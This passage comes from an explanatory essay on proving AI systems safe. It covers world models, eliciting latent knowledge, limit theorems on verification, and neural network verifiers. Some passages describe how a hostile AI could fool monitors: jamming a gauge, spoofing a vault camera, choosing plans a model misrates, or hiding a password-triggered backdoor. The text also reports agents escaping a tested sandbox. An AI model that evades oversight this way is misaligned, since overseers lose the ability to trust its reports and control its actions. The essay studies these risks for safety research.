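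Barwise worried more about models of a computer's surroundings. Many bugs arise because designers failed to anticipate a situation or something a user might do. Barwise wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users.

### A proof about a water tank

Suppose a world model M describes a tank like this:

- The tank holds 100 litres and starts less than 80 litres full.
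- Water flows in at no more than 3 litres a minute.
- A controller reads the level every 5 minutes. If it is 80 litres or more, the controller opens a drain that removes 5 litres a minute until the next reading. Otherwise it keeps the drain shut.

The specification F is that the tank never overflows. If a reading is below 80, at most 15 litres can flow in before the next one, so the level stays below 95. If a reading is 80 or more, the drain removes water faster than it comes in, so the level falls. The level therefore never passes 95, and a proof checker would accept a formal version of this argument.

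Now suppose water really flows in at 5 litres a minute during a storm. If the controller reads a level just under 80, another 25 litres flow in before its next reading. The level would reach almost 105, so the tank would overflow. The proof is still valid, because it is about a tank that never receives more than 3 litres a minute.

Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem, but asking where the 3 came from might. Someone who learned that it was the highest inflow recorded in a dry year would want a larger number. With a limit of 5 in the model, the engineers could open the drain at 70 litres instead of 80. The level would again stay below 95, but the tank would store less water.

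The model also leaves out blocked drains and faulty gauges. Ladkin discusses Brian Cantwell Smith's argument that every model has to leave out some details, because leaving them out is how it isolates the regularities that matter. The people who approve M therefore have to judge what it omits as well as what it contains.

### From physical laws to black boxes

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Towards the bottom of the scale, people can inspect less and less:

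| Level | World model | What a person could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None, because F must hold in every possible world | F itself |
| 4 | A simplified model, with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics | The laws and the simplified model |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect, perhaps written by AI, that human experts have fully audited | Every variable and every link |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates many such models | Individual models, and how much weight the system gives to those that scientists already use |
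| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data and the AI's design | The data and the design, but no list of assumptions |

The theorem about sorting lists is at level 5 because it holds whatever the world is like. The tank example cannot reach that level because some possible worlds have heavier storms. Dalrymple and colleagues put careful hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. They think writing a model by hand gives people the best grasp of what it assumes, but they doubt that people could write an accurate enough model of an economy or an ecosystem entirely by hand.

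Alternatively, language models could write the world model as a program. People may be able to read it, because language models learn to program from human code, but making its predictions accurate is harder. Learning the model directly from data is another option, but it often produces systems that are confidently wrong in new situations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that an AI can translate into ordinary language and back with little error. This keeps the theories readable, but it may exclude the most accurate ones.

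A world model is hardest to make both accurate and readable when it covers human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a highly accurate, understandable model of people, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They would instead have the world model list a range of things each person might do, and require the proof to hold for all of them. The list is easy to read, but fewer useful systems can meet this requirement as the list gets longer.

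A single world model can also mix levels, for example by describing an AI's sensors rigorously and the people around it much more loosely.

### Several models at once

If the engineers are unsure about the inflow, they can consider several values. Suppose they think the highest inflow will be 3 litres a minute with probability 0.9, 4 with probability 0.08 and 5 with probability 0.02. The original controller prevents an overflow at 3 and 4, so they can prove that the probability of an overflow is at most 2 per cent. Alternatively, they can require a proof for each of the three values. The original controller then fails, and the one that opens the drain at 70 litres passes.

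A set of possible values is safer when nobody has good grounds for assigning probabilities, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty. Ammann wants ARIA's modelling tools to handle both kinds of uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that including uncertainty makes a guarantee reflect how reliable the world model is, but this is true only if people judge the uncertainty well. For example, an inflow of 8 litres a minute would make either controller's tank overflow, but the set doesn't include it.

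Software can also check while the system is running whether observations still fit M. If the tank gains more than 15 litres between readings, the inflow must have exceeded 3 litres a minute. If the level rises from 30 to 55, the controller can open the drain at once, and the level will stay at 55 even if the inflow stays at 5 litres a minute. But if the storm starts just after a reading of 79, the tank overflows before the next reading.

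In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the monitor would try to predict such problems and hand over to a backup system in time. The backup has to meet a smaller specification in a world model with fewer assumptions. The car might no longer reach its destination, but it should still stop without hitting anyone.

No monitor of this kind can detect a fault that makes the observations look normal. If the tank's gauge sticks at 60, its readings match what M predicts for a dry week. A hostile AI would have reason to cause such a fault.

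### When a model has no place for people

The tank's specification is about the water level, which is a variable in M. A specification for an AI that acts among people would refer to people and harm. If M is learned from data, it may have no variable that represents either, even if its predictions are excellent. The specification then has no definite meaning in M, so there is nothing to prove until someone translates those terms into M's variables.

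de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied this problem in agents that replace one model of the world with another. An ontology is the collection of things and states that a model takes the world to consist of. De Blanc imagines an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may not mention atoms at all, and its goal no longer refers to anything.

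De Blanc tested a possible solution on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

The method searches for translations between the two models, one in each direction, that let either model simulate the other. For example, translating a position in the new model into the old one, using the old model to predict the effect of a step to the right, and translating the result back should give an answer as close as possible to the new model's own prediction. In the best of ten runs, the right-hand end of the new corridor matched the right-hand end of the old one, so the translation still identified where the agent should stand. The new middle place matched each of the two old middle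 places with a probability of about one half.

A goal of standing in the third of the four places would have been less clear. The same translation would give the new third place a value of about 0.5 and the new fourth place a value of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is right if its owner wanted it next to the right-hand end, but wrong if the owner wanted it two steps from the left. These were the same place in the old corridor, so the original goal doesn't determine which one the owner wanted.

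De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. Any such translation would also become part of the trusted base, because a proof about the translated F is useful only if the translation preserves what people meant.

People could avoid translation by writing F in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc objects that people care about the world itself, and that an agent might manipulate the readings. For example, a controller could satisfy a rule that a gauge must never read above 95 by jamming the gauge at 60.

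### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this danger with an AI that guards a diamond. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it.

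The model has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, because otherwise it could not have predicted the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train a "reporter" that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They contrast two reporters that training might produce:

- **A direct translator** finds the answer in the model. If the model records what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the diamond among those points.
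- **A human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video.

People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and in those cases an honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answers. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. If the specification F requires the reporter to say that the diamond is safe, and the reporter is a human simulator, an AI could provably satisfy F by fooling the camera.

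Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to teach people everything the model knows. But training an accurate model might take much less computation than finding an explanation of it that people can follow. The most accurate model "may simply throw away" familiar concepts such as the diamond. The researchers worry most about models whose workings are too messy to count as either a more detailed or a more general version of human ideas.

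### Progress since 2021

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the answers a person watching the video would consider possible.

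The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then looked for a method that does not require locating the diamond in the model. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason the diamond appears on camera, which is that light reflects from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the normal reason no longer explains it, so software could raise an alarm without a definition of a diamond.

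This would need a precise account of what counts as an explanation. ARC does not expect a proof for a complex model, so the method would at best provide weaker evidence than a theorem. Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, estimates in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about the worry over human simulators. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that becomes fully capable at the training task will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an honest AI or an imitator. No method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest one. Methods that look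 inside the network might still succeed. The theorems assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so they leave out the ontology problem, which would make honest reporting even harder.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make honest answers more likely. During training, the model learns how its answers should differ under weaker and stronger oversight. After training, people ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. This works only if the model correctly extends the pattern to an evaluator that nobody could provide in training.

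The most encouraging result concerns which concepts two models are bound to share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two models that make the same predictions about several observable things. They prove that a concept in one model can always be worked out from the other if it meets two conditions:

1. It accounts for everything the observable things have in common.
2. Any one of those things is enough to work it out.

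Temperature is an example, because two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, and once we know it, the details of one part reveal nothing more about the other. The result also holds approximately when a concept nearly meets the conditions. Without further assumptions, no other concepts have this guarantee.

If the observable things are camera images, the diamond's presence fails the second condition when somebody may have tampered with a camera, because its image no longer shows whether the diamond is there. Harm is an even worse candidate because it depends on a baseline that people choose. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people and neural networks seem to share many concepts in practice. This is a reason to hope that a translation exists, but a proof about harm would need a specific translation that people had good reason to trust.

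### Narrow tasks

Much of this trouble disappears if an AI has a narrow job. The tank controller needs no concept of a person. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that M needs only as much detail as F and the system's use require. A few pages could describe the tank, its pipes and its valves, and an engineer could understand the whole description.

But M must also include every way the AI can affect the world. Suppose the tank's controller can send messages to the operator who sets the inflow. Whether the inflow stays within the limit of 3 litres a minute then depends on how the operator responds, so M would have to describe the operator too.

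A job can also sound narrow and still need a vast model. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a diagnostic system, which needs a model of the human body, and a system for stabilising the climate, which needs a model of the climate. The case for narrow models is therefore strong for firewalls and valve controllers but weak for a general alignment solution, which has to work in many different settings.

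### Testing a model by its predictions

When a model's predictions keep coming true, people often trust it without understanding it. Barwise thought successful prediction is usually the only evidence that a model fits the world. Relying on this evidence works well when people know what the model is predicting and can measure it. For example, a neural network could forecast the tank's inflow from weather data. Engineers could compare its forecasts with thousands of days of measurements and add a safety margin. They would not need to know how the network works, because they would still understand what a litre a minute is and why too many make the tank overflow.

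Predictions are less useful for finding out what the parts of a model mean. Wentworth and Lorell note that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. A model of the vault could predict every video perfectly, and people would still not know which of its variables, if any, stood for the diamond.

Tests can also miss the cases that an AI will choose. Suppose M wrongly rates one plan in 10,000 as safe. A test of 1,000 random plans has a 90 per cent chance of including no such plans. An AI that searches a million plans will come across about 100 of them, and a hostile AI would pick one on purpose. Even an AI with no hostile aims could favour such plans if the harm that M overlooks helps with the task.

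New conditions cause a similar problem. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that nobody knows which changes in a neural network's inputs might make it stop working, because nobody understands why it works. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that using powerful AI is itself likely to create new conditions.

They also argue that good enough world models must be possible if AI can be dangerous in the ways that worry them most, because an AI could not reliably carry out complicated plans without predicting their effects. This is a good reason to think that accurate models can exist. But the AI's own model could be accurate enough to plan a theft even if people could not tell which part of it represents the diamond.

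## Whether useful proofs about trained networks can be found

Suppose people have settled the specification F and the world model M, and the alignment solution S is a trained neural network. Even if S meets F in M, the proposal fails unless an AI can prove that it does. The proofs about seL4 and the 123 software libraries were about ordinary code, in which each instruction has a definite job. A network is a very long formula containing millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusted to produce good results, not to make a proof easy.

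### What undecidability rules out

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that seems to make verifying AI hopeless. He proved that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

The same limit applies to rules about what a program does, such as never deleting a user's files. A procedure that could correctly judge whether any program follows such a rule could also be used to determine which programs eventually finish, which is impossible. Nayebi's theorem on corrigibility relies on the same argument.

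None of this prevents a proof about a particular program. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only prints "hello" and stops doesn't delete any files.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single run of a network that accepts prompts up to a fixed length, because a computer could in principle try every prompt. In practice there are too many to try, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows a 470-digit number of 100-token prompts. The theorem does apply to an agent that runs a network in a loop with unlimited memory.

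### Three limit theorems from 2026

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) classifies statements by what it takes to prove them. A single example is enough to prove a Σ1 statement such as "this program has an exploit". "This program is safe" is a Π1 statement, which covers every input and every number of steps, so no number of passed tests proves it. The paper's example is a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from it by combining weaknesses that no test had covered.

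Kang and Kim prove that a more capable AI does not remove this limit. Suppose an AI suggests attacks on a program, a checker tries them, and a rule determines when to stop. For infinitely many unsafe programs, the search will end without finding an attack, however good the AI's suggestions are.

This theorem is about searching for attacks, and it does not rule out an AI finding a proof of safety. Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, stays true after every step and rules out any violation. For the water tank, the invariant was that the level is never above 95 litres, and checking that no single step could break it was enough to cover every possible future. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system so that its safety can be proved, rather than look for a proof afterwards, but developers of neural networks usually build the network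 first and leave any proof for later.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that approves programs only on evidence a machine can check. If the rule is never to perform some forbidden action, no gatekeeper can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. The proof constructs a program that the gatekeeper must miss:

*Search for evidence that would make the gatekeeper approve this program. If you find it, perform the forbidden action.*

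A gatekeeper that makes no mistakes can never approve this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is also only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's code.

If only a program's first T steps matter, running it for T steps settles the question. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take roughly that long on some program, so reading the code cannot always be faster than running it.

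These are worst cases. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the programs whose safety could be determined, a 128-step test caught every unsafe one. A hostile AI could write programs that wait longer before doing anything unsafe, but a gatekeeper that requires a valid proof of safety would reject them. It would also reject some safe programs, which matters little if the AI can submit a provably safe program that does the same job. The theorem does not settle whether the most capable systems lack a usable proof.

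Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a measure of how much information a text contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let x be a record of one thing an AI did, including its input and output. Hasan proves that, once n is large enough, no sound formal system can prove any statement of this form:

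*x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n.*

If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print the x in it. The program would contain little more than the rules of the formal system and the number n, and even n = 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits to write. So x would have a short description, which contradicts the proof.

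Hasan concludes that no formal verifier can certify all complex behaviour that complies with a policy. This does not follow, because the obstacle is proving that the behaviour is complex, and a verifier only needs to prove that it complies. Suppose a policy limits a car to 50 kilometres an hour, and a record contains a million random sensor readings and a speed of 30. A checker can easily confirm that 30 is less than 50, even if it cannot prove that the readings are complex. Hasan suggests attaching a proof to each output as a remedy, but if the conclusion were right, some of those proofs would not exist.

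### What network verifiers can prove

A network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a range of inputs, and either proves that a property holds throughout the range, finds a counterexample or gives up. For example, take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, and this output:

*y = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x)*

Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y is at least −1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because it combines the smallest first term with the largest second term, and no single x produces both.

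The verifier can split the range at zero. If x is between −1 and 0, the second term is 0 and y is at least 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so y is again at least 0, which completes the proof. A large network has many places where such a split might help, and each split can double the number of cases.

Thirteen tools entered this year's main competition for network verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. Their problems included these:

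| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Its turn advice obeys rules across ranges of flight conditions |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Variations of a sentence get the same label |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image leave its label the same |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels leave the label the same |

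The size of the VGG16 network is somewhat misleading, because some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Most of the properties are also far simpler than avoiding harm, since they concern small changes to particular inputs. A network can be stable under such changes and still give terrible answers.

Proving even these properties takes a lot of computation, and making networks easier to verify can reduce their accuracy. One set of verification problems used image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to verify. The most accurate classifier labelled 85 per cent of small photographs correctly, whereas ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent correctly. A leading verifier could prove that the label was correct and stable for 60 per cent of the photographs, and it reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph on another 14 per cent.

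The proof about the sentence classifier covers only a small part of the system. A much larger language model first turns each sentence, sometimes a medical question of the sort people ask chatbots, into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks only the small network that takes those numbers as input, so the theorem remains true even if the language model gives a dangerous question the wrong numbers.

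A verifier's result also deserves less trust than a proof that Lean's kernel has accepted. The organisers test counterexamples by running the network, but they generally can't independently check a claim that a property holds, so they accept it unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool that came second took two months to build, and Claude did most of the work under the direction of two researchers. AI will probably improve these tools quickly, but someone who fears a hostile AI would want them to produce proofs that a small program can check.

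None of this work comes close to covering a modern language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that methods for following whole sets of inputs through a network had not been scaled to pretrained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, even for proofs about their outputs. The paper gives a way to prove that a particular internal mechanism works the same way under small changes to an input. This is useful for checking explanations, but it covers only inputs close to those someone has already examined.

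### Neural certificates

A proof can cover every state a system may reach, and not just inputs close to known ones, if an AI supplies an invariant. One way to write down an invariant is a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state so that:

1. Every starting state has a number of at least zero.
2. Every unsafe state has a negative number.
3. No step leads from a state with a number of at least zero to one with a negative number.

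The system can then never reach an unsafe state. For the water tank, 95 minus the level is a barrier function. It is more than 15 at the start and negative if the tank overflows. The controller's rule guarantees the third condition.

For a more complicated system, people may not know a suitable formula, but they can train a small network, called a neural certificate, to do the same job. Nobody has to understand how the network produces its numbers, because a verifier can check the conditions directly. This illustrates the proposal well, since an untrusted AI can do the creative work without having to explain it.

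The competition's examples are small, however. One set has nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables, and certificates with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another concerns the stability of a drone and uses a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion as the world model. The resulting theorem is about that network, so people would still have to compare the network's behavior with real flights.

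An AI that advises people has far more than six relevant variables.

### Proofs that use an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether understanding a network reduces the work needed to prove things about it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

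The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of lists. There are 64⁴ possible lists (about 16.8 million), so a computer could also find the exact accuracy by checking every one.

Each network had learned a simple method. An attention mechanism assigns a weight to each number in the list, and this weight roughly triples when the number increases by 1. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

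Knowing how the network's parts fit together makes a much shorter proof possible. For example, the researchers proved that the network must get the list 10, 40, 25, 7 right if it gets certain simpler lists right. These combine the largest number, 40, and the last number, 7, with either 10 or 25, but never both. Many of the original lists share the same simpler lists, so there is far less to check.

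A shorter proof still also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It treats all numbers well below the maximum as a group and assumes the worst about them. The researchers tried 102 strategies in all, including these:

| Strategy | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
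| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group them, with cruder sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The difference between the last two rows comes from a trick. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that bounds the two parts separately has to allow for 0 from the first and −10 from the second. Moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before bounding them avoids most of this error. To see that the trick will help, someone has to know that both parts depend on y.

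Gross and colleagues measured understanding by how many free parameters a proof leaves unexplained. A proof that tries every list leaves about a billion, one that tries only the simpler lists leaves about 16,000, and the shortest proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs generally left less unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a very simple task and doesn't establish that these patterns hold for all networks.

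The main obstacle was noise, meaning small unexplained errors. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out in the real network. When the researchers approximated each of several components separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

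A guarantee of average accuracy would also be weak protection against a hostile AI. A network guaranteed to be 95.3 per cent accurate could still be wrong on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists, and whoever built it could choose which ones.

### Later compact proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations of small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of such networks, but neither led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. With their new explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks, three times faster than by trying every input.

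*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines networks that add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so that 50 + 20 = 11. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of one layer without explaining how it worked. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in the layer computes the area of a thin rectangle, and that together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. They used known methods for bounding the error of such approximations to prove a useful limit on the layer's error without running it on every pair of numbers.

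In all these cases, people had to find an explanation and write the proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that summarises the activity in many layers of the original network as a single list of features. The researchers tried it on language models that write simple stories, the main one with 33 million parameters. They proved something useful about individual layers, but their guarantees for whole models were still worthless, because the features interact in ways the proof has to treat as errors.

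### Who needs to understand the network

These results suggest that an AI will need to understand S, in some sense, to prove useful things about it. Trying every input is impossible for a large network, and a shorter proof has to use some regularity in how the network works. The AI's understanding could take a form that doesn't resemble a human explanation, such as an invariant with a million terms.

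People may not need this understanding themselves. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the compact-proofs method can test any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever its source. Wu and colleagues designed their checking program to return a true bound even if the explanation is false. A misleading explanation from a hostile AI would therefore produce a guarantee that is weak but still true. Someone who received the proof would still only need to read the statement and its definitions.

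The proposal therefore also depends on progress in interpretability, although AI systems could do most of that research. If S works through a vast number of unrelated rules, it may have no explanation much shorter than S itself, in which case even a more capable AI could not find one. If a good explanation exists, people could ask the AI to translate parts of it. Gross and colleagues learned from their proofs that one part of the network hardly depended on its input.

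### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate typical noise instead of assuming the worst. They refer to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded Gross and colleagues' research. ARC calls such estimates heuristic arguments, which are made by treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

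Suppose 100 errors each raise or lower a network's score by 0.01, and the network gives a wrong answer if together they lower the score by 0.5 or more. In the worst case they lower it by 1, so a proof that uses no other information about the errors can't rule out a wrong answer. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the chance of a wrong answer is about 3 in 10 million.

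The second figure is much more useful, but its accuracy depends on the assumption that the errors are independent. A hostile AI could build a network in which all the errors point the same way for one secret password. If someone discovered the password and added it to the argument, the estimate would change, whereas a valid proof never needs this kind of revision.

A program could use such an argument to estimate risks or detect unusual behaviour, even if nobody could read the argument. ARC's plan for noticing a stolen diamond depends on using arguments this way, but the plan still lacks precise rules for which arguments count and how to combine them.

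### Programs in place of networks

Another way around the difficulty is to have AI replace networks with ordinary programs that are easier to verify, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) tried this with part of a language model about the size of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The task was to decide whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark.

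Somani removed some hard-to-verify operations and replaced selected attention heads, the parts that choose which earlier words to use, with short programs. A solver then proved that the resulting mechanism makes the right choice for 1,280 specified prompts, and that small changes to its final internal values do not alter that choice. The check took 67 seconds. The theorem does not cover other prompts, and Somani found one for which its conclusion does not hold.

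The changes that prepared the model for verification made it slightly worse at predicting text, raising its loss (average error) from 3.13 to 3.21. Isolating the mechanism was the greater difficulty. When Somani applied the same approach to matching brackets, it gave exact results only if he kept all 144 attention heads, even though the two tasks seem almost identical.

In an earlier experiment, Somani installed a program in a tiny model and trained the model further to restore its performance. The model then gave the right answers without relying on the program, so a proof about the program would have shown nothing about how the model reached its answers. Somani had to restrict the training to prevent this bypass.

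Replacing a whole network with an ordinary program would lose far more capability. An ordinary program can sort a list or control a valve at least as well as a network, but nobody has written one that can hold a conversation as well as a language model. An AI might write a much longer program than people could, but if most of the program's ability came from a huge table of learned numbers, proving things about it would be as hard as proving them about the network.

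An intermediate design lets a network make choices within limits that a program enforces. For the water tank, a network could decide whether to open the drain whenever a reading is 85 litres or less. Above 85, a simple program would open it regardless. If the inflow never exceeds 3 litres a minute, the tank cannot overflow whatever the network does, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. However, the program sometimes drains water that the network correctly predicts the tank would have room for. For an AI that gives advice, nobody knows how to write a comparable rule, because a program would have to recognise when the advice is dangerous.
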